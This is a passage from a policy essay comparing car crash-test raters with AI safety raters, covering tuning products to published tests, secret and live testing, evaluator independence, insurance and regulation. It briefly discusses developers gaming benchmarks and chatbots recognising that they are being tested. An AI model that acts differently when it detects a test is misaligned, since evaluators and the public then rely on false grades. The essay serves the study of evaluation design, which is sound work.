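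Raters can make building to the test harder by asking for a dated example of each policy in use, such as the minutes of a meeting at which the safety team delayed a release, with trade secrets blacked out. A company that has never had to delay a release won't have such minutes. Asking for examples also makes the rating more like an audit, and companies may refuse to provide them.

### Remedies and what they cost

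The passenger-side crash was a variant of a published test. Variants are even easier to make for a chatbot. A rater can reword a request, translate it, or attribute it to a nurse instead of a student, and then publish the scores on the familiar and new prompts side by side. If a chatbot gives bad answers to 1 per cent of the familiar prompts and 6 per cent of the variants, its developer has probably built to the test. The main work is checking that the variants are no harder than the originals, because otherwise the extra difficulty could explain the gap. Variants also work only once or twice before companies prepare for them too.

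A rater can also choose at random what to test. In 2012, for example, IIHS could have announced that it would toss a coin for each model to decide which side to test. In the numerical example, each feature would then have an equal chance of earning the same reward, and the company would put 2.5 units into each. The total would still be 5, but neither seat would be neglected. The drawbacks are that a car strengthened on only one side would pass half the time, and that protection for drivers would improve more slowly, which Zuby wanted to avoid.

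In the example, worst-case scoring gives the same result without relying on chance. If the grade depends only on the weaker feature, as in Euro NCAP's lower-score rule, the company again puts 2.5 units into each. But the rater has to test both features every time, which doubles the number of cars it crashes. Worst-case scoring can also lower a grade by chance. If a chatbot has 12 hazard categories and each has an independent 1 in 20 chance of an undeserved "poor", the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A rater should therefore repeat the test in the weakest category before letting that category decide the grade. Worst-case scoring gives companies no reason to improve a feature that the rater doesn't measure.

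Secret prompts, such as AILuminate's, stop a developer from practising on the exact questions. But the rater has to send each prompt to the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to find the whole test in its own records. Ghosh and colleagues' 12,000 AILuminate prompts would be much less secret after a few rounds. If the rater replaced a third of them each time, it would need 4,000 new prompts per round, and it would have to test some older chatbots on them to learn whether the test had become easier. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding badly written prompts, which matters if a developer wants to appeal a poor grade.

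A rater can avoid special versions like Meta's by testing the live product. Researchers exposed Volkswagen this way, by measuring its diesels' exhaust on ordinary roads. For a chatbot, the rater would use ordinary accounts and disguise its requests as normal use, which should also make it harder for the model to recognise a test. Real users' conversations would be the best disguise, but the rater would need the users' consent. Live tests also cost more per attempt, the developer may suspend the accounts, and a tester can't ask a live agent to attack a real company.

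Live tests don't need to cover every product to be useful. Suppose a real improvement costs a company 5 and tuning the model to the published test costs 1. Tuning saves the company 4, so it will prefer the real improvement only if the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss is more than 4. If the rater runs surprise tests on a quarter of the products, the loss must be more than 16. IIHS uses a mild form of this: it lets carmakers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, and has said it would run occasional audit tests. A carmaker caught submitting a false result risks its reputation with buyers, but an AI developer caught tuning to the test may lose very little.

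The remaining remedy is to change the criteria. IIHS studies real crashes for injuries that its ratings fail to capture, and IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) traces the small overlap test to a 2009 study of this kind. An AI rater would need incident reports that it doesn't yet have. New criteria also introduce errors. To launch its back-seat test a year earlier, IIHS at first used a simple measure of how high the shoulder belt sat, and told carmakers that it would switch to a better one after validating it. The simple measure gave some cars an artificial benefit. When IIHS changed the scoring in February 2024, five vehicles' ratings rose and eight fell. Launching a year earlier was probably worth the 13 corrections, although people who bought one of the eight may have relied on a rating that was too high.

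Old tests also take time and money, so raters eventually have to drop some. IIHS stopped rating roof strength in 2022, but a federal standard similar to its requirements for a good rating had come fully into force by 2017 (IIHS, 2025). A carmaker that now weakened its roofs below that standard would be breaking the law. An AI rater would have no comparable legal minimum to rely on if it dropped a jailbreak test that every company had learned to pass, so it might have to keep running the test for years to check that they still passed.

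## Can a rater be independent and see enough?

Surprise tests and fresh prompts cost money, and a rater paid by the companies it grades may find it hard to fail them. But a rater that stays independent of those companies may not see enough to grade them well. Car raters have a mild form of this problem.

### Who pays for car ratings

More than 100 insurers fund IIHS, and carmakers don't. According to IIHS's *Membership*, those insurers write 94 per cent of private car liability premiums in the United States. Insurers set their premiums in advance, so they gain whenever there are fewer or milder crashes than they expected. Because they compete, they eventually pass much of the saving on to customers.

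The number of members matters as much as their motive. If a testing programme cost $10 million a year and cut claims across the industry by $100 million, an insurer with 5 per cent of the market would save $5 million, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. If insurers with 94 per cent of the market shared the bill by size, the same insurer would pay about $530,000. No single insurer would pay enough to dictate the results, and carmakers couldn't cut off the money.

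Insurers and drivers don't always want the same things, though. An insurer saves money when a bumper is cheaper to repair, but loses nothing when a car warns a driver who is already paying attention. Insurers' funding of IIHS may not be why it has no test for false alarms, but car buyers would have had more reason to ask for one.

IIHS normally pays for the cars it crashes, but a maker that asks for a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car, according to the institute's *About our tests*.

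Euro NCAP's members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, but carmakers pay for some of its tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a member, a carmaker or another organisation can nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests and for publishing the result. A carmaker can't avoid a bad result by declining to pay, because a member can nominate any car on sale.

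Carmakers often want a rating ready for the launch, before dealers have cars to sell. The test cars may then have to come from the factory, where a maker could prepare special ones. Euro NCAP therefore requires production cars and selects them at random. If staff find a prototype part in a test car, they repeat the test and withhold the star rating until they have the new result. For the maker's next two models, Euro NCAP must wait until a month after the first deliveries and use a stricter selection method, such as taking cars from dealers' stock.

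Euro NCAP has the final say on which laboratory tests a car, but it normally accepts the sponsor's choice. A laboratory might go easy on a carmaker that could switch to another laboratory, so no make can use the same one more than three times in a row.

### Where car raters depend on the maker

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) requires the maker to verify the results of five tests for any system that works only on mapped highways. A car that failed all five could get up to 95 of the 160 possible demerits: 30 each for attention reminders, emergency procedures and safety features, and 5 for cruise control resuming. A maker that misled IIHS about these results could turn a poor rating into a good one, though owners might eventually notice.

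For some crash tests and crash-prevention tests, IIHS lets makers run the test themselves and submit the data. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) explains which makers qualify. A maker redesigning a car IIHS has already rated may submit its own driver-side small overlap test, but an established maker with an entirely new model may not. A maker with no IIHS record may submit only a passenger-side small overlap test, after IIHS has run the driver-side test itself and rated the result good.

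IIHS asks for video, photographs and sensor readings from the crash. Once it has decided the rating, it destroys everything except summary figures. Manufacturers are probably more willing to share data on those terms, but no outsider can later check whether IIHS interpreted the data correctly.

Euro NCAP relies on makers' documents for driver monitoring and for smaller items. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), for example, the maker describes how the car's cruise control responds to a change in the speed limit, and the laboratory checks this on the road. If a maker withholds required information, the car scores nothing for that part of the assessment, or, if the maker is also the sponsor, testing doesn't start.

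### The ties of AI raters

AI companies are among the members of MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate grades, as if carmakers helped run the body that writes crash tests. The companies can supply engineers who know how chatbots fail, but they also have an interest in lenient definitions of failure. No system had earned an "excellent" when Ghosh and colleagues described the benchmark, so the members evidently hadn't made the test easy enough for every system to get the top grade. Keeping AILuminate's prompts secret protects the grades only if MLCommons also withholds them from its member companies' staff.

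The possible conflict at the Future of Life Institute is about policy. One of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter the institute organised in October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably.

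The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits people to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition, especially when a company's leaders sign. That is a fair reason to record who signed. But a company could have excellent safeguards and still think a ban unwise, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the rater.

The effect on the grades is small, but it could change the order of companies with close scores. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed, is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, where the institute found no signatories. Reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the signature decided the order. Another indicator in the same domain is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The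 institute could report these two indicators separately from the grades so that neither affects a company's score.

It does leave the grading to outside reviewers, whom it chose partly because they had no conflicts of interest. One of the seven reviewers leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company that opposes such regulation might expect that reviewer to be less sympathetic, although the role is not a financial conflict.

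Organisations that test models before release have more direct ties to developers, because the developer decides whether to give them access. In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI listed only CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR as free of financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. It said that Apollo Research, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the security company Irregular had no governance ties to it, but left them off its lists of testers without financial ties or commercial dependence and didn't explain why. OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive.

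Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions. This rule prevents the most obvious kind of pressure, but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. No AI developer has announced anything like Euro NCAP's limit of three tests in a row at one laboratory.

### What each kind of access shows

A rater with an ordinary subscription is the most independent, since it needs nobody's permission. It can test whether the product as a whole resists misuse, but it can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The table shows what a rater gains from each further kind of access.

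| Access | What the rater can judge | What it still cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | How well the product resists misuse by customers | The model without its filters, unreleased models |
| Model with filters off | How well the model itself refuses | What it could do if it never refused |
| Model with refusals removed | How dangerous it would be if its safeguards failed | Whether the company would notice misuse |
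| Designs of filters and monitors | Where a well-informed attacker would strike | How staff use models inside the company |
| Access like an employee's | Internal incidents, monitoring and risk decisions | Anything the company withholds |

OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had given at least one outside tester a model with its refusals removed. Google DeepMind switched off filters but did not provide such a model. OpenAI also showed the UK AI Security Institute the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. With this information, which an outside attacker would have to guess, the institute could find weaknesses that might otherwise have taken it far longer to discover.

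Access before release also has limits. Two companies said the longest continuous access they had given any tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped the number of requests, which makes rare faults easier to miss, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers.

Running a test can also reveal it to the company being tested. Google DeepMind says it does not log outside testers' prompts or the model's answers during pre-release testing. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. A rater with secret prompts should insist on such terms, though it would have to trust the company to follow them.

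The tested model may differ somewhat from the one customers get. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and didn't mention the changes in its public summary. A rater could repeat a sample of its tests through an ordinary account on release day, which would take little effort and would catch a large change.

The company may also control what the public learns. OpenAI's testers can publish their findings on a released model without permission, but they need approval to publish results from before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own model reports include about outside tests.

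### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI promised a similar approach.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the company builds its models.

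Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and won't need approval.

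These terms were hard to reach. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. OpenAI's plans are less clear. In its survey answers, given before the September promise, it described a pilot in which METR regularly assesses the risks of AI that does AI research or escapes human control.

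Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR's arrangement with Anthropic does well on access and fairly well on freedom to publish. METR's independence is more doubtful, because Anthropic chose METR, supplies its equipment and could presumably end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

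Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (a company building the most advanced models). He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

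Krell is right about one-off failures but less so about repeated ones. Suppose the team has time to read a tenth of the company's incident reports, chosen at random. It would have a 10 per cent chance of reading about a failure that happened once, but an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reading about at least one case of a failure that happened 20 times. A small team can therefore learn a good deal about how a company usually behaves, provided it picks the reports itself.

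An embedded team also sees only one company, so it is not yet a rater. Placing teams of six at all nine companies in the Index would take 54 people with rare skills, and METR had already decided against testing GPT-5.5 directly, partly for lack of capacity. Different teams might also judge by different standards. A rater could address this by asking every team the same few questions, such as what share of internal agents' work the company monitors, and publishing the answers side by side. It could also copy Euro NCAP's rule on missing information, except where a team thinks the company had a good reason to withhold something.

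### Insurers, developers or governments

If developers neither choose nor pay their evaluators, someone else has to. Insurers are the obvious candidates because they have served IIHS well, and Frazier suggested them in 2023. Their interests would match the public's for harms that lead to claims, such as a chatbot's part in a fraud. They would have much less reason to pay for tests of harms that their policies exclude or that nobody can trace. They would also have too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because an insurer with $10 billion in assets loses no more in a $500 billion catastrophe than in a $10 billion one. If only a few insurers covered AI, each would also have more influence over the rater than any one member has over IIHS.

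A levy on developers could raise enough money to match the industry's salaries. But the rater would then depend on the companies it grades for money, so the design of the levy would matter. Suppose developers pay 0.05 per cent of their revenue, the industry takes in $100 billion a year, and one company accounts for 40 per cent of it. The rater would receive $50 million a year. If a bad grade led that company to withdraw its main product, the rater could lose up to $20 million of this. Under a voluntary levy, the company could withhold the same amount by leaving. A legislature could avoid both problems by fixing the total at $50 million a year for several years and dividing the bill among whichever developers remain, though developers would still lobby over the total.

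Governments can fund a rater without money from developers, and they can require access by law. But they also buy AI, regulate it and want their own country's companies to win. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. A rater funded by the same government would struggle to convince anyone that its next grade for Anthropic, good or bad, was unrelated to the dispute. Governments can also stop publication, as American officials did with CAISI's assessments in June 2026.

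Of the three, a compulsory levy with a fixed total has the conflict of interest that is easiest to manage, because the law can separate those who pay from those who grade. The money could go to a board that includes neither developers nor the government departments that buy from them. Insurers could pay extra for tests of the harms they cover. The board could also hire the embedded evaluators, assign them to companies and move them every few years, so that Anthropic would no longer choose who examines it. Developers might prefer evaluators they already know and trust with their secrets, and they could refuse to admit the board's choices unless the law required it.

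## What makes companies act on a rating?

Even a rater with steady funding and good access can't force a company to act, but carmakers often act on IIHS grades. Kia built its 2027 Telluride, a midsize SUV, with headlights that IIHS rated marginal, then switched to better ones, and in September 2026 the car won the institute's top award. By contrast, four leading AI developers weakened safety pledges while an expert panel was grading them. Much of the difference is in who relies on the grade and what the company loses if the grade is bad.

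### How an award reaches car buyers

Few people compare half a dozen test results for every car on their shortlist. IIHS therefore condenses its main results into an award, Top Safety Pick, with a higher tier called Top Safety Pick+. To win, a car has to reach a minimum grade in every required test. IIHS set these minimums for 2026:

| Test | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap front crash | Good | Good |
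| Moderate overlap front crash, with a dummy in the back seat | Good | Good |
| Side crash | Good | Good |
| Headlights, on every version of the model | Acceptable or good | Acceptable or good |
| Braking for pedestrians | Acceptable or good | Good |
| Braking for other vehicles | Not required | Acceptable or good |

The braking systems must be standard equipment, so a maker can't qualify by offering a good one as an expensive option. In the last test, which is new to the criteria this year, the car approaches a dummy car, a motorcycle and a lorry trailer at 31 to 43 mph (50 to 70 km/h).

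A car must meet every requirement to earn an award, so one weak result disqualifies it. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), the Toyota Crown Signia earned a good grade in five of the six tests but a marginal in the moderate overlap test, so it received no award. Toyota knows which result was responsible, and so do the dealers who sell its rivals. The Nissan Kicks was in a similar position until Nissan changed the rear seat belts, and IIHS gave it a Top Safety Pick in October.

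IIHS raises the minimums for its awards as cars improve. In 2025 an acceptable grade in the moderate overlap test was enough for the lower award, but in 2026 both awards require a good one. Even so, 63 vehicles had qualified by late March 2026, up from 48 a year earlier. None was a minivan, which Harkey called disappointing for vehicles that families are supposed to buy.

The grade for driver-assistance safeguards isn't part of either award. Tesla's Model Y won Top Safety Pick+ in September 2026 with a good grade in all six tests, and it would have won no matter how easily drivers could misuse its driver assistance. The results IIHS published with the award included two grades that don't count towards it, for seat belt reminders (marginal for the Model Y) and for how easily parents can fit a child seat, but had no column for safeguards.

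IIHS used Model 3s to test both of the Tesla systems it rated poor in 2024, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*. In late 2025 the Model 3 won a Top Safety Pick (IIHS, 2025). Tesla has changed its software since the 2024 ratings, so the newer car may well have better safeguards. But a buyer who sees the award has no reason to look for a separate grade for its safeguards.

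IIHS doesn't explain the omission in its 2026 award announcements. One reason may be that it has graded only 14 systems, far fewer than the number of models competing for the award. Another may be that many cars have no partial automation, and it would be perverse to deny them an award for lacking something IIHS regards as a convenience. IIHS could avoid the second problem by applying the requirement only to cars that offer partial automation. Euro NCAP does something similar when it takes driver-monitoring points off the star rating of a car whose assisted driving scores badly.

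### Consumer Reports tests driver monitoring itself

When IIHS announced its safeguard programme in January 2022, it said that Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products and publishes the results for its members, would take the grades into account once they were available.

Consumer Reports already had its own tests. Its *Driver Monitoring Systems by Ford and GM Are Only Ones to Earn*, published the same day, describes its tests of systems from five carmakers and the two extra points it gave cars with Ford's BlueCruise or GM's Super Cruise. If a car had driver assistance but inadequate monitoring, Consumer Reports planned to deduct two points starting with 2024 models and four points for 2026 models. It also reserved the right to withhold points if a carmaker handled video from the cabin camera badly, because drivers who distrust the camera are less likely to accept it.

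Consumer Reports still deducts points, according to its article *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars*. IIHS results can raise or lower a car's score, and the article mentions the pedestrian braking test but not the safeguard grades. Consumer Reports also has a simpler safety rating of Basic, Better or Best. Its criteria for 2026 and 2027 include IIHS grades for crashes, headlights and braking, but not for safeguards. Consumer Reports may use the safeguard grades without announcing it, but nothing it has published suggests that it kept to the 2022 plan.

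The most likely reason is that Consumer Reports doesn't need them. It has no crash laboratory, so it quotes crash results from IIHS and the government. But it has a test track, including a 1.5-mile loop for driver assistance, and it buys every car it tests from a dealer.

The two raters have also disagreed about GM's Super Cruise. Consumer Reports rewarded it for its driver monitoring in 2022, but in 2024 IIHS rated it marginal overall and its driver monitoring poor. The cars were not identical, and IIHS wants a system to track the driver's hands as well as her eyes and head, whereas Consumer Reports cares mostly about whether the car checks that she is watching the road. GM could reasonably have concluded that it had little to fix. When raters disagree, each has less influence, though a buyer may learn more from two tests than from one.

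### Who buys AI on the strength of a grade?

A chatbot subscriber has little reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect strangers. An employer or government department has more reason to, because it may have to answer for what the system does, and it buys thousands of subscriptions at once. But there is no public sign that any large company or government requires a grade from AILuminate or the AI Safety Index before buying.

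Corporate buyers more often ask for certificates, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found the required procedures in place. Buyers can't use it to work out which of two certified developers has the chatbot that is harder to misuse.

The American government has used its buying power for other purposes. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to put terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If a company cares more about customers like the Pentagon than about its reputation, a high grade for a safeguard won't persuade it to keep that safeguard.

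Some car buyers would likewise prefer an assistance system that never reminds them to pay attention, but no single buyer is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker.

### Insurers price cars on claims

There is little evidence that a good IIHS grade directly makes a car cheaper to insure, even though insurers fund IIHS. When IIHS announced its 2026 awards, it noted that the cheapest Top Safety Pick+ winner starts at $22,290 but made no claim about premiums.

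Insurers have better information than a grade, namely their own claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute publishes insurance losses by make and model. Actuaries have a standard way of deciding how far to trust such a record:

expected claims = Z × the model's own record + (1 − Z) × the insurer's earlier estimate

Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here *n* is the total years of driving the insurer has covered across all cars of that model, and *K* reflects how much claims vary by chance. If *K* were 1,000, the insurer would give the model's own record a weight of 20 per cent after 250 car-years and 90 per cent after 9,000. A crash-test grade can improve only the earlier estimate, which soon has little weight for a popular car.

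A safeguard grade probably has even less effect. The studies of Nissans and BMWs found no further reduction in insurance claims from partial automation once a car had the crash-prevention features, so insurers have no obvious reason to charge less for partial automation with good safeguards.

Even if a grade changed the premium, the car's owner would pay it, so the carmaker would be affected only if buyers compared premiums before choosing a car. Insurers have influenced car design mainly by jointly funding a rater, and much less through the premiums each charges.

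### Insurers and AI

AI differs on both points. Insurers have hardly any claims data, so *n* is small and they must rely mostly on the earlier estimate. Testing the system is one of the few ways to inform that estimate. The customer is also often the company that built or deployed the AI system, so a higher price reaches someone who can fix the fault.

Some insurers already offer cover for AI risks that can depend on a test. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they often base policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. One seller, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has backing from the Lloyd's of London market and combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, the standard it publishes for AI agents. But insurers generally keep such results to themselves, so other buyers can't use them to compare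 products.

The available cover is also small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A discount for good safeguards on a $50 million policy would be too small for such a company to notice.

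An insurance discount for well-rated AI agents could matter a good deal to a small business. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell, an American insurer, will start selling a policy in January 2027 for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. The policy covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or acts without a required approval. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Cowbell will charge less for agents that do well in a test, but if it did, thousands of small customers might push developers to pass it.

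Most insurers have moved faster to exclude AI than to cover it. Older policies often covered AI accidents because they didn't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury involving generative AI from a company's general liability cover, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI.

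By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That figure counts filings with state regulators, not customers who have lost cover.

Exclusions like these apply regardless of how good a company's safeguards are. Suppose two hospitals use AI to write up consultations. One has tested its system thoroughly and the other not at all. If both their policies contain Berkley's exclusion, they lose the same cover. An exclusion may still push a hospital towards a specialist insurer that tests AI systems.

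Specialist policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A company whose developer replaces the model every few months would need to check that its cover still applied, just as a rater needs to check its grades. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict reading could exclude every modern chatbot, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control a model's output.

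Some people in the industry want the government to take on part of the liability. This would make large losses insurable, but it would also weaken the pressure on developers, who would no longer bear the full cost of a disaster. The government could require testing in return.

### When tests become law

Regulators have sometimes turned raters' findings into requirements for every car. In its first test of seat belts, Consumer Reports found that two-thirds failed basic checks of safety and durability, and it campaigned for a federal standard until the government made one compulsory in 1968. Later it refused to recommend any new SUV without electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers. Most makers had fitted stability control before it became mandatory in model year 2012. This is Consumer Reports' own account, and many others pressed for the same rules.

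A law binds carmakers that don't care about ratings, and it stays in force after raters lose interest, as happened with roof strength. Laws also tend to come only after most of the industry already complies. That makes them easier to pass, but it leaves buyers of the worst cars waiting longest for the improvement.

Lawmakers have begun to include outside assessors in AI rules before any rating has been shown to work. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028, but buyers could use them to compare developers only if someone published the findings in a comparable form.

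Two California bills deal with the assessors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. This enrolment scheme resembles a licensing register more than a rating. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. That protection could be worth far more money to a developer than a good rating in a magazine.

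Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers may sign a code of practice to show compliance. Those who sign should bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, demand access for them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

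The White House accord of September 2026 is much less demanding. The Associated Press reported that leading technology firms had agreed to police themselves. The six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a harsh report might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

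These measures rely on audits, certificates and evaluations rather than a public scorecard, and a rater could use all three as evidence. A regulator could also save effort by auditing the companies with the worst grades first. A company wrongly given a bad grade would then face an inspection but keep its right to sell.

### Does publicity work by itself?

AI scorecards get little support from buyers, insurers or regulators, so they depend mostly on companies' concern for their reputations. The Index is the best test so far of how much that concern achieves, and its summer 2026 results are discouraging. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute had graded in the previous edition, one improved its overall grade, three kept the same grade and four received a lower one.

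Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached specified dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers wrote that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Dropping such a pledge barely lowers a company's score in the Index. If every reviewer lowered its grade for safety frameworks from a B to a B-, its overall score would fall by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05. A drop of a whole letter would lower the score by only 0.17. Pausing while rivals carried on, by contrast, could cost the company months of sales. Anthropic weakened its pledge and still has the best grade for safety frameworks of the nine companies.

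A law can also give companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a firm pledge to pause is now a legal risk. It is unclear whether this influenced the four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* and the institute's own report both describe the retreat but don't establish why it happened.

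Twenty carmakers voluntarily promised IIHS, NHTSA and Consumer Reports that they would fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new vehicles, and they kept the promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced in December 2026 that they had met the last target, for vehicles weighing between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds fully loaded. That target was easier than it sounds, because only five of the 20 make such vehicles for the American market. Still, the pledge had a deadline and a percentage that anyone could check, and the carmakers reported their figures publicly. Because they had all made the same promise, fitting the brakes did not put any one of them at much of a disadvantage.

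A pause pledge has few of these advantages. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing down or pausing, but only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They haven't settled what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended. A bad grade can embarrass a company that breaks its promise, but it doesn't give the company any assurance that its rivals will keep theirs.

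Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, and a comparison with China supports that explanation. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai received grades too, but none of them has published a framework. If the grades had been the main cause, one might have expected at least one of the three to respond. A low grade from an American institute may matter less in China, though, and Mistral hasn't published a full framework either, although it is subject to European law.

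Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that more than half of them answered, after very little interest at first. He may be right, but outsiders can't see those discussions, and he has an obvious stake in the claim. Answering also takes little effort and earns credit in the Index. xAI, which had answered before, didn't this time.

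A company can also reject the rater's standard. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection is somewhat convincing for filters but much less so for whistleblowing, where Mistral also scored badly.

Even for cars, it is hard to separate the effect of grades from other causes. The share of tested vehicles that earned IIHS's top rating for braking for pedestrians in daylight rose from 21 per cent in 2019 to 59 per cent in 2023, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *IIHS challenges automakers with tougher TOP SAFETY PICK award criteria*. IIHS had made the test part of its award, but carmakers were also fitting automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles under their pledge and improving the technology anyway.

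IIHS's 2025 awards did not depend on its newer test of braking for other vehicles, yet more than 70 per cent of the 85 vehicles it tested from that model year earned a good or acceptable grade. After the test became a requirement for the higher award, the share rose only to about 77 per cent. Makers may have improved their cars early because they expected the requirement, or the cars may already have been good.

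After IIHS started the small overlap test, makers altered 97 vehicles, and some makers strengthened only the side that IIHS crashed. This is the strongest evidence that grades change cars, because new technology or general concern for safety would have improved both sides.

Researchers could look for the same kind of pattern in AI. Suppose the Future of Life Institute wrote 20 new questions about company practice, chose ten at random and announced that those ten would count in the next edition. If companies improved much more on the announced questions than on the others, the grades would be the most likely cause. The institute would have to keep the other ten secret, and the experiment would work only once or twice.

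Nobody can yet compare driver-assistance safeguards over time, because as of January 2026 the only grades were those IIHS published in March 2024. Some carmakers have surely improved their systems since then, but without new grades it is impossible to say how many, or whether the publicity contributed.

### Why more reliance also rewards cheating

Giving grades more leverage seems the obvious remedy, but it makes a false grade more valuable too. Take again the company that can pay 5 for a real improvement or 1 to tune its product to the test, with a one-in-four chance that a surprise test catches the tuning. If a good grade is worth *G* and the company loses all of it when caught, its expected gains are

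real improvement: G − 5

tuning to the test: 0.75 × G − 1

| Value of a good grade | Gain from real improvement | Gain from tuning | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −0.25 | Do nothing |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | Tune |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | Tune |
| 20 | 15 | 14 | Improve |

A grade that nobody relies on does not change what companies do. As reliance grows, a company first gains from cheating by tuning its product to the test. It prefers to improve the product only when the grade is worth more than 16. If the rater caught only one tuned product in 20, that threshold would rise to 80.

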